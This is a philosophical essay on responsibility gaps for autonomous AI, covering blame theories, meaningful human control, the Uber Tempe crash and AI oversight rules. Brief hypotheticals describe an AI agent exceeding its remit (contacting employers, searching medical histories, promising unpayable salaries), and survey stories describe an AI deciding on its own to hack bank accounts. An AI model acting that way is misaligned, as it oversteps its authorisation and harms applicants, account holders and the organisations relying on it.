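Danaher borrows the term "autonomous power" from Thomas Hellström for how much a machine can do without a person directing it. This power increases with the variety of actions the machine can take and of places where it can take them. A landmine has very little, because it can only explode. A self-driving car has much more, though nearly all of its actions are part of driving.

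The learning lifts are more like the landmine than Matthias's discussion suggests. Their manufacturer could not predict which passenger would wait too long, or when, but could easily have foreseen that somebody would. The city's ranking system is also limited, since the worst it can do is put people in the wrong order.

Suppose a city gives a general-purpose agent an email account and internet access, and tells it to find 20 good bus drivers by the end of the month. The agent might rank applicants unfairly, but it might also write to their current employers, look for their medical histories online or promise a salary that the city cannot pay. The developer, which trained the model for thousands of uses, may never have thought about hiring bus drivers, and the city may have little idea what the agent will try. As Cooper and colleagues point out, when developers don't make clear what a general-purpose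 model is for, it is hard to divide the blame for a harmful use between them and the organisation that adopted it.

The more things a system can do, the less likely it is that anyone foresaw the particular act that went wrong. On Matthias's standard, the gap therefore grows as systems become more general, and it would be widest for AGI. Thompson's standard requires less foresight, but someone must still have expected the right kind of mistake, and the kinds become vaguer. A clinic warned that a system may order the wrong strength knows exactly what to check, but a city warned that an agent may do something harmful with an email account knows only that it should think hard before giving the agent one.

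## Replies to the responsibility gap

Some philosophers would say that the city already knows enough to be blamed. If it gives an agent an email account knowing that the agent may do harm with it, the city has chosen to run that risk, and we can blame it for a bad result even though nobody foresaw the particular email. This reply rejects Matthias's demanding standard for blame. Others accept the standard and try to design machines that people can control. Still others concede that sometimes nobody is to blame. Some of them argue that someone must put things right anyway, and some that a gap in blame can be welcome.

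### Foreseeing the kind of harm

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends the first reply with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not have steered away and did not know that a seizure would happen on that journey, but knew that one might and drove anyway. The chapter concludes that the driver is responsible, so responsibility cannot require control over events once they are under way.

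The chapter applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Nobody can predict which cyclist a car will hit, but the kinds of accident a car can have are limited, and an owner who has never thought about them should have.

Blame depends heavily on how broadly we describe the kind of harm, since a warning of "something harmful" is too vague to support much of it. A fairer test might be whether the description was specific enough to suggest a precaution. The city's vague worry about the email account passes because it suggests having a person read each message before the agent sends it. For a system with thousands of uses, some harms will probably fail the test. The chapter accepts that there may be a gap when the consequences are unforeseeable.

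In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) object to a similar argument about people who knowingly gamble on a machine. They point out that a careful traveller who knows that criminals sometimes rob tourists is not responsible for being robbed. The example isn't ideal, since the traveller is the victim and the robber is obviously to blame. A healthy, careful driver is a better example. The driver knows that cars kill people, but we do not normally blame them for hitting a child who runs into the road.

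So knowledge of the risk cannot be the whole reason for blaming the driver with epilepsy. It also matters whether the risk was reasonable. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and a doctor had cleared them to drive, many of us would not blame them.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) makes reasonable care central to responsibility. In Königs's example, an engineer working alone builds an autonomous vehicle, so the problem of many hands does not arise. Once the vehicle sets off, the engineer can neither control it nor predict precisely what it will do. The engineer has made no effort to anticipate the dangers, and the vehicle injures some bystanders. Königs thinks the engineer is plainly responsible, because the vehicle's autonomy does not excuse negligence, let alone recklessness or malice.

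Königs challenges anyone who believes in responsibility gaps to give an example of behaviour that would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause damage, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous. They could instead insist that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, but that is very hard to believe.

The clinic that tested its ordering agent for months is not obviously an example of a responsibility gap. If it had tested an ordinary dispensing machine just as carefully and the machine had then failed in some new way, we would also call that an accident. The case looks more like a gap if we compare the agent with the employee it replaced. An employee who carelessly ordered syrup at five times the strength would be to blame, but when the agent does it, perhaps nobody is. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines the gap by this kind of comparison. Königs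 replies that the answer depends on which imaginary employee we choose, because an employee misled by a misprinted label would not be to blame either. That is true, but we can usually describe the employee well enough to make the comparison. Autonomous agents take over decisions for which we used to blame people, and this seems to be what worries most believers in the gap.

Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because many people are responsible when it causes harm. If Kiener is right, we still have to work out how much each of them should answer for.

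### Whether a blameless harm leaves a gap

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that no gap exists even if everyone took reasonable care and the agent still made a child ill. Danaher (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace the harm to people who deserve blame, they are responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then we are wrong to demand a culprit, and no responsibility is missing.

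The argument does not settle the problem that Danaher raised in 2016 and called the retribution gap. A demand for a culprit can lead to scapegoating even when the demand is mistaken.

Part of this dispute is about the word "gap". Königs allows that there may be gaps but doubts that they matter. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, answers that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had largely anticipated this reply. If a gap is defined as a case where holding someone responsible would be appropriate, he would say that there are no gaps. Either way, we still need to settle whether we lose anything important when a machine causes harm even though the people behind it were careful.

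Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that a responsibility gap might weaken the incentive to be careful, because people who can legitimately avoid blame will make less effort to prevent harm. Königs replies that only careful people benefit from a gap, since we may still justly blame careless people, make them pay compensation and punish them.

This seems right as an argument about justice, but Königs deliberately sets aside the penalties that people actually face. A company that skipped a safety test may look from the outside just like one that ran it, especially if neither kept good records, and may then escape blame it deserves. A better theory of blame would not help with this problem, but better disclosure and logs would.

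Another possible loss is respect for the victims. Sparrow holds that we owe our enemies someone who can answer for their deaths. Königs replies that an army could honour the dead in other ways, such as a monument or a minute's silence, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly points to funerals, which affirm a person's worth without identifying a culprit. These replies are only partly persuasive, because a monument from an army that refused to explain how the civilians died would not show them much respect. But the army could give that explanation even if no one was to blame, so respect may require accountability more than blame.

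*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people often lack full knowledge and control of what they do, and that we hold them responsible anyway. But it argues that Tigard never explains what justifies this practice. Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, it argues that holding people responsible is justified because it helps them become more responsible. This is a good reason to criticise a developer whose foresight was poor, since the developer may try harder to foresee problems next time, but a much weaker reason to blame one that did everything it reasonably could, because other developers might conclude that taking care makes no difference to whether they are blamed.

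### Control through design

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that people can be responsible for events they do not control. A different reply is that designers can give people more control than Matthias thought possible. The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Militaries often require only a human operator somewhere in the chain of decisions. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics find this requirement too weak because the operator may have too little time and information to do more than accept what the system proposes.

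*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of what would be enough for such control. It builds on the work of Fischer and Ravizza, from whom Matthias also took the requirement of control, and sets out two conditions.

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: the system's actions can be traced to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designed it or interacts with it.

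*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking concerns whether the system's behaviour would change if the reasons of the people in charge changed. Tracking is more abstract than the causal link that engineers usually think of as control, such as the one between a steering wheel and the wheels of a car, and it does not require anyone to be holding the steering wheel.

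The clinic's agent could fail either condition without failing the other. Suppose it orders the same strong syrup whether the clinic treats adults or small children. Tracking fails because the agent doesn't respond to the patients' age, which is an important reason to choose a weaker syrup for children. Tracing could still succeed if the manager understood this flaw and how it could harm a child, and had accepted the job of checking for it.

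Suppose instead that the agent takes the patients' age into account and asks a nurse whenever it is unsure. The manager who set it up has left, and the new manager believes that it only counts bottles. The developer never imagined that anyone would use its model to buy medicine. Tracking succeeds because the agent behaves just as the clinic would want, but tracing fails because nobody connected with the agent understands what it can do. No one may notice this failure until the agent makes its first serious mistake.

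On this account, the original manager could have been in control while at home on Friday evening if the agent would have responded to the right reasons. This account improves on the view that control means being able to intervene at every moment, because that view would rule out most useful automation.

Good design should make uncontrolled harm rarer, but it does not remove the difficulty that Matthias began with. A learned system can pass every test of tracking and still fail in a situation that nobody tried.

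Designers also have to decide whose reasons count. The nurse wants a full cupboard by Monday, the owner wants a low price, and the child's parents want the right dose. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of physicians, points out that tracking requires someone to establish which norms and values the system should follow. An agent that perfectly tracked the owner's wish to save money could be dangerous, and the owner would then be accountable for giving it that aim.

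There is little agreement on how to apply meaningful human control in practice. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, found no consistent view of which conditions are essential. Tracing appeared in 17 of the records it examined and tracking in 12. The review quotes recommendations from an initiative of the engineering body IEEE that automated weapons have audit trails and that learning systems be able to explain their reasoning to their operators. These measures are sensible, but an audit trail mainly helps people discover afterwards that a weapon failed to respond to a relevant reason.

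Meaningful human control may be most useful for spelling out what reasonable care involves. If a company's tests show that its agent ignores a patient's age and the company releases it anyway, the company has been careless, and on Königs's view we can blame it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope that the approach can address all four of their responsibility gaps. It seems best suited to active responsibility, because the tracing condition requires finding someone who understands the system before anything goes wrong. It helps much less when a well-designed system has already hurt someone even though the people in charge of it understood it.

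### Taking responsibility without fault

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that nobody may be to blame in such a case, but argues that the people who built the system should still take responsibility for the harm. Strict liability law could make them pay, and a professional code could discipline them, but Goetze regards both as workarounds that assign the burden to someone without explaining that person's moral connection to the harm.

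Goetze finds the connection in a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A truck driver who is sober, alert and obeying every rule hits a child who has run into the street. Passers-by may be deeply upset, but the driver will feel something they do not, because the driver hit the child. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. We would rightly tell the driver that it was not their fault, yet most of us would think something was wrong with a driver who simply agreed and carried on with the deliveries.

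According to Goetze, such feelings make sense because the limits of our own agency are often unclear. The driver wonders what they could have done differently. A parent helped form the character of a child who misbehaves, and a dog's owner trained the dog that bites. Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement. AI developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the rewards and decide when to stop training. These choices shape what the system does, even though nobody chose the harmful act.

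Feelings alone would be of little use to the child's parents, but Goetze argues that entanglement also gives people reasons to act. Strong entanglements create obligations, while weak ones create reasons that other considerations can outweigh. For example, it seems worse for parents to ignore harm done by their young child than for a citizen to ignore harm done by the state. Goetze's suggestions for developers include apologising, offering compensation, explaining what happened and correcting the system, all of which the victims could reasonably ask for.

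The step from regret to obligation is the weakest part of the argument. The truck driver ought to stop, help and tell the parents what happened, but it is much less clear that the parents could demand compensation from a driver who did nothing wrong. Goetze also measures the strength of an entanglement by how important the connection is to a person's identity. Oddly, this means that an engineer who sees the work as central to their identity could owe the victims more than a colleague who built the same model just for the salary, and a company that cared only about profit might owe the least.

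Goetze also argues, more practically, that developers are in the best position to anticipate what their systems will do and to correct them afterwards. This seems a better basis for some of these duties. It gives developers a duty to explain and repair, regardless of how they feel about their work, but does not so easily give them a duty to compensate. That duty may need a separate argument, such as that whoever profits from a risky product should pay for the harm it causes.

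Goetze adds that entanglement entitles developers to some credit when their systems do good. A company can hardly deny all responsibility for its model's failures if it takes credit for the successes.

None of this would satisfy parents who want somebody punished. Their case for punishment would be stronger if the developer learned of the wrong order and left its model unchanged.

### Accepting some gaps

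Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. For example, a doctor with two patients, aged 80 and 50, can save only one.

Danaher borrows a comparison from Williams to explain why the conflict does not disappear once the doctor has decided. Someone who believes they married on a Friday and then discovers it was a Saturday gives up the first belief. Someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York may still long for New York while lying on the beach. Moral conflicts resemble the second case, so the doctor may still feel that they failed the patient who died, even if the choice was reasonable.

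People sometimes cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict. They can also face the choice and live with the guilt, or hand the decision to somebody else, which often just moves the distress to that person. For example, social media companies employ moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to, and the moderators suffer for it. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but Danaher argues that we gain this advantage only if we don't then trace the choice back to a person and blame them for it.

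The argument is narrow, as Danaher mostly acknowledges. It applies only to tragic choices, and only to reliable systems that take the competing obligations into account. Ordering the wrong syrup was not a tragic choice, because there was a right syrup and no obligation to buy the other one. The same is true of ranking bus drivers unfairly. The argument is more relevant to decisions such as how to divide a health budget between hospitals.

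The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation reduces responsibility even there. He thinks hospital managers who let a machine allocate the budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher answers with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. The farmers are responsible for going to arbitration, but not for where the arbitrator draws the line. Danaher adds that if the choice was truly tragic, it was probably unfair to blame anyone for the outcome in the first place.

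The second answer is stronger, but it makes the machine less important. If it is unfair to blame a doctor for a tragic choice, we could just stop blaming doctors. Danaher hopes machines will help us do that.

The comparison with arbitration also leaves out the fact that farmers can usually ask an arbitrator for reasons. Danaher thinks that an opaque system may sometimes be better for tragic choices, because a transparent one forces people to confront exactly what they are sacrificing. An opaque system might be a relief to the managers, but a patient whose ward has closed would have no way of finding out why.

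Companies could abuse the argument too. Rubel and colleagues, whom Danaher discusses, use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's responsibility by handing a decision to someone or something else. Their example is Facebook, whose automated system helped advertisers target anti-Semitic groups. The company promised changes but denied responsibility for what had already happened, citing the system's complexity. On Danaher's view, a careless company could also offer the excuse that its system had faced a tragic choice.

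Danaher replies that there is no blame to launder if the choice really was tragic, and that people should openly establish that a choice is tragic before they delegate it. The open discussion provides most of the protection, since a careless company can call any choice tragic. But if managers have to publicly justify delegating a choice, they are accountable for that decision, and the responsibility gap is smaller than Danaher's title suggests.

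The insurance funds Danaher proposes would help victims, but careful companies would subsidise careless ones unless each company's contribution depended on its safety record.

### How people assign blame in experiments

Many of these arguments rely on what "we" would say about an imaginary engineer or driver. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked members of the public about cases of this kind. They ran five studies with people recruited online in Britain and the United States, 50 in the first study and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a short story in which someone hacked bank accounts and caused financial losses. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party caused the harm, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the harm would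 have been without that party's contribution.

The table gives average ratings from four of the studies.

| Story | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human asks AI to make money; AI decides to hack (first study) | 42 | 80 | 45 | 78 |
| The same story (second study) | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Human tells AI to hack; AI does so | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
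| AI sets its own goal and decides to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack; human does so | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks human to make money; human decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |
| Human asks AI to make money; story describes AI as a language model and a separate tool | 25 | 69 (model), 78 (tool) | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

When the human had asked only for money, participants mostly blamed whoever decided to hack. But when one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, they blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse an order. Once the AI could choose the method, letting it choose the goal as well made little difference to how causal participants judged it to be.

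The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the company had found in testing that its system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants blamed the user more than the company, but thought the company was better able to foresee the harm. In the other version, the user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the company had never run the tests. Participants judged the company and the AI about equally important as causes. Adding the company lowered the ratings for the user, especially in the second version, but hardly changed those for the AI.

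Participants in the survey held people responsible even when the AI had acted on its own. A survey can only show whom people blame, whereas a responsibility gap is a case in which blaming anyone would be unfair, so this result does not show that the public has rejected the gap. Most people might blame a truck driver who had done nothing wrong, for example, and their blame would still be unfair.

The results also give a reason for caution. In the last study, the user made the same innocent request as in the second, but the average blame fell from 50 to 28 when the story described the AI as two components instead of one. If the ratings measured how much blame the user deserved, it is hard to see why the number of software components should matter so much. A company could apparently reduce the blame its customers receive by describing its product as several components.

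A high blame rating for an AI is also hard to interpret. Some participants may have thought that the AI deserved punishment, while others may only have meant that the fault lay in the software. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* argues that our responses to wrongdoing make sense only if the target can understand them and respond appropriately. Participants could give the AI 78 points for blame without considering whether it met that condition.

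The ratings still matter in practice because a jury may share these intuitions. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. If a court knows how easily the description of a system shifts blame, it can at least make sure both sides describe the system fairly.

The experiments are less useful for the central dispute, because the developer behaved badly in both versions of the story. It either ignored its safety tests or failed to run them, and Königs and most believers in the gap would agree that such a company is to blame. They disagree about a developer that ran every reasonable test and acted on the results, and none of the stories included such a developer.

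## When a human supervisor takes the blame

In one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, the user left the AI unsupervised. Organisations that run autonomous systems often avoid this by assigning someone to watch them, such as a safety driver in a test car or an employee who approves an agent's payments. If the system then causes harm, the supervisor may seem obviously to blame because they were there to stop it, even though some supervisors have very little chance of doing so.

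### Why frameworks put a person in charge

One reason to have a supervisor is to catch mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that someone has to judge a flexible agent's actions while it is running, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do and people who check only the finished output miss some errors. A supervisor may also know things the agent doesn't, such as that most of the clinic's patients are small children. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems that performed better with a person steering them than on their own.

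Another reason for having a human supervisor is accountability, since an inspectorate can summon a supervisor but not an AI agent. Relying on this reason alone is more dangerous, because an organisation can then appoint a supervisor who can take the blame for harm but can't prevent it.

The main forms of supervision differ in what happens if the supervisor does nothing. If a nurse has to approve each order that a clinic's AI agent proposes, an inattentive nurse can leave the clinic without supplies. If the agent places orders itself while the nurse watches and can cancel them, an inattentive nurse lets every order go through, including the wrong ones. If a manager only reviews the orders at the end of the month, the first wrong order will arrive whatever the manager does, but a careful review could prevent a second.

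Blame works differently in each case. When someone approves an order, we can ask whether that decision was reasonable. We usually blame a watcher for failing to notice something, which is harder to judge, and a reviewer for failing to act on a pattern. Many systems mix these forms of supervision. IMDA, the Singaporean authority, describes four levels of human involvement, ranging from approving every action, through approving only important steps, to observing an agent that needs no approval.

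### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless reported the accident mainly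 as human error.

The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, is a harder case. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when the aircraft needed to descend to regain speed. At one point the wings' angle to the airflow was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

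Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover. But two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and people lose skills they rarely use. Regulators also certified the autopilot as working correctly as long as it gave the pilots a specified time to take over, so an accident caused by a bad handover can only be the pilots' fault.

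Elish's argument concerns how the public and the press assign blame, and it rests on a few well-known accidents, so it does not show how often operators are blamed unfairly. They are not always blamed; after the Therac-25 overdoses, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Operators are probably at more risk of unfair blame in the first days after a dramatic accident, when a video of a person doing something wrong is easier to understand than a design flaw.

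### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. In the driver's seat was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign legal fault.

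| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg; classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
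| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert; plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control as the driver turns the wheel | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

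The car's sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software discarded her earlier positions every time it reclassified her, so it could not recognize that she was crossing. Uber trained its drivers to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks but had not programmed the software to do so.

Uber had also added the one-second delay before hard braking because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the system gave the driver no warning. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, not if it could only reduce the impact. Volvo's emergency braking was off because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's system. In a simulation by Volvo, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, Volvo's braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

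Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another. Either way, she was not watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react to prevent the crash.

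The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more test cars. It had no dedicated safety manager. It recorded its drivers on camera, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

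Uber could hardly claim that the problem was unforeseen. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its checks were infrequent, so it had good reason to suspect that there were more violations. After the crash it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that raise an alert within seconds when a driver looks away.

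The criminal cases ended very differently for the driver and the company. Sheila Polk (2019), a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, reviewed the evidence because the local office had worked with Uber before. In a March 2019 letter, Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. Polk also doubted that the widely viewed video of the collision showed what a driver could have seen, and recommended an expert analysis.

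Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", Newsday reported. Her lawyer said once Uber had left her alone in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

Elish discussed the case before it ended and treated Vasquez as a possible moral crumple zone. That description seems only partly right. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on false information, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake, and nobody made her look at a phone. She deserves some blame. But only Uber could have put a second person in the car, checked the recordings or changed the rule on braking, and blaming Vasquez does not make Uber's decisions on these matters more reasonable. The outcome looks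 unfair mainly because she was held criminally responsible and the company was not.

### How well people supervise machines

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it seems to be working. Researchers have found this among air traffic controllers and in simulated industrial plants, and investigators have found it in aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. The problem tends to get worse as machines improve, because people are less likely to notice a failure if failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

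Automation bias is a closely related tendency to trust a machine's output too much, especially when it has been right before. A complacent nurse doesn't look at the clinic's order, while a nurse with automation bias may read it carefully, notice the unusual strength and assume the agent had a good reason for choosing it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human who checks each decision and shift the blame to that person when a decision turns out badly.

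Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it proposes. The public could then review the justification. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but it would be slow, and an agency buying a new kind of agent may have no evidence to offer.

Supporters of human oversight could reply that a person who catches some errors is better than nobody, and the studies in which people improved an agent's performance support them. This justifies having a supervisor but not relying on one. Uber mistakenly treated an attentive driver as a substitute for emergency braking, when it could have used both.

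*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising AI agents, suggests that paying attention is not enough either. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though how often they found defects varied a great deal, so they had little sense of when to check more carefully.

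This is a small study, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that research on oversight relies heavily on artificial checking tasks or on theory. The result still matters for blame. A camera would have shown these participants doing their jobs conscientiously, so the remedies Uber adopted after Tempe would not have helped them.

### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should be able to remain aware of. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

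The city that ranks applicants for bus driver jobs would come under these rules, because the Act treats hiring as high-risk.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The 2026 date is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether Article 14 already binds a particular company.

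The article is better than merely requiring a human somewhere in the process, and its focus on design answers part of Green's criticism. Its treatment of automation bias is weaker, because drivers at Uber knew they were supposed to watch the road, and knowing about a bias does not reliably prevent it.

Singapore's guidance is more open about the limits of supervision. IMDA states that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". It asks organisations to reserve human approval for where it matters most, including irreversible actions, decisions in fields such as health care, and any unusual behaviour by the agent. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. Software should monitor the agent's other activity and alert someone to anything suspicious, and an agent should not be able to go ahead just because its supervisor is unreachable.

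The Chinese company Tencent gave IMDA an example from its coding agent. The agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends. When the agent proposes a complicated command, it adds an explanation in plain language. A command that looks suspicious needs fresh approval even if the user has allowed similar ones before.

IMDA also wants organisations to check the supervisors by tracking how often they reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take to decide. These figures are easy to collect but can mislead. If a nurse approves each of an agent's proposed orders within three seconds, the nurse may have stopped reading them, or the agent may be making no mistakes. A clinic could find out by occasionally inserting a wrong order to see whether the nurse catches it.

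If *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is right that people need to supervise agents as they work, and IMDA is right that they cannot do this for every agent, then some errors will get past everyone even under IMDA's approach. An organisation can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can do, but it should not blame whoever was on duty for an error that its own checkpoints were bound to miss.

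### When blaming a supervisor is fair

Blaming a supervisor for failing to stop a machine is fair only if they had enough time, the right information, the authority to step in and suitable training. Time and authority give the supervisor control, and information and training provide the knowledge that blame requires.

The supervisor needs time to notice a problem, understand it and act. The alert in the Tempe car sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, so it would be absurd to blame Vasquez if her only task had been to respond to alerts. But her task was to watch the road, which gave her a few seconds. Office workers can run out of time because of their caseload. *Green*, a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

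The supervisor's information has to be good enough to reveal the fault. The operators at Three Mile Island did not have such information. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could have obtained it but did not run the right check. In a real job, their blame would depend on whether a competent person would have thought of that check.

A supervisor's authority has to exist in practice as well as on paper. IMDA suggests that organisations could require supervisors to give a written reason before approving or rejecting a high-risk action. If a company required reasons only for rejections, approving would be easier, and supervisors under pressure would soon learn to approve.

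Training must cover how the system fails and give people practice in taking over. IMDA adds that supervisors need expertise in the work itself, since someone who can't program can't judge an agent's code. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, in a programme that used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians. The younger Air France pilots had much less practice at the kind of flying they suddenly had to do.

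Vasquez met all four conditions reasonably well, so some blame is fair. But the conditions describe a single moment, and her job was to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened. Even a conscientious driver will sometimes lose focus, and an employer that makes a pedestrian's life depend on this never happening is to blame for that choice. Similarly, if the clinic gives a nurse 300 orders to approve between patients and the nurse misses the wrong syrup, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload.

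## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

The organisation that set the nurse's workload may have bought the clinic's ordering agent from a software company, which built it on another company's model. All three organisations made decisions that affected the order, and each can argue that another should have stopped it.

### Four principles that can disagree

Four common principles for dividing responsibility can assign responsibility to four different parties in the same case. Suppose the model's developer saw in testing that the model substitutes similar products, but told nobody. The software company charges a fee on every order the agent places. The clinic decided that orders need no approval. The wholesaler, which takes orders from hundreds of clinics, could easily have added a warning for any strength a clinic has never bought before.

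| Principle: the party that should answer is the one with the most... | Party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the risk | Clinic | It switched off approval |
| Knowledge of the risk | Developer | It had seen the substitutions |
| Benefit from the activity | Software company | It earns a fee even on wrong orders |
| Ability to prevent or repair the harm cheaply | Wholesaler | It needed only a simple warning |

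The principles conflict less if we separate the senses of responsibility. Control and knowledge are the conditions for blame, so they count against the clinic and the developer. It would be strange to blame the wholesaler just because its software was easy to change, but the ease of changing it is a good reason to ask the wholesaler to add the warning now. Benefit is a better guide to who should pay than to who did wrong, but it is hard to apply because everyone in the chain gained something, including the clinic, which saved staff time, and the wholesaler, which made a sale.

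The search for the cheapest precaution owes much to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Which precaution is cheapest can depend on the number of customers. Suppose that approving orders costs each clinic $1,000 a year in nurses' time, and that the developer could stop the substitutions for $50,000. Approval is much cheaper for one clinic, but for 200 clinics it costs $200,000 a year, so correcting the model would pay for itself in three months. This is a reason to expect more of developers whose models have many users. But a correction that helps clinics may frustrate other customers who want an agent to buy a substitute when, for example, their usual brand of coffee has sold out.

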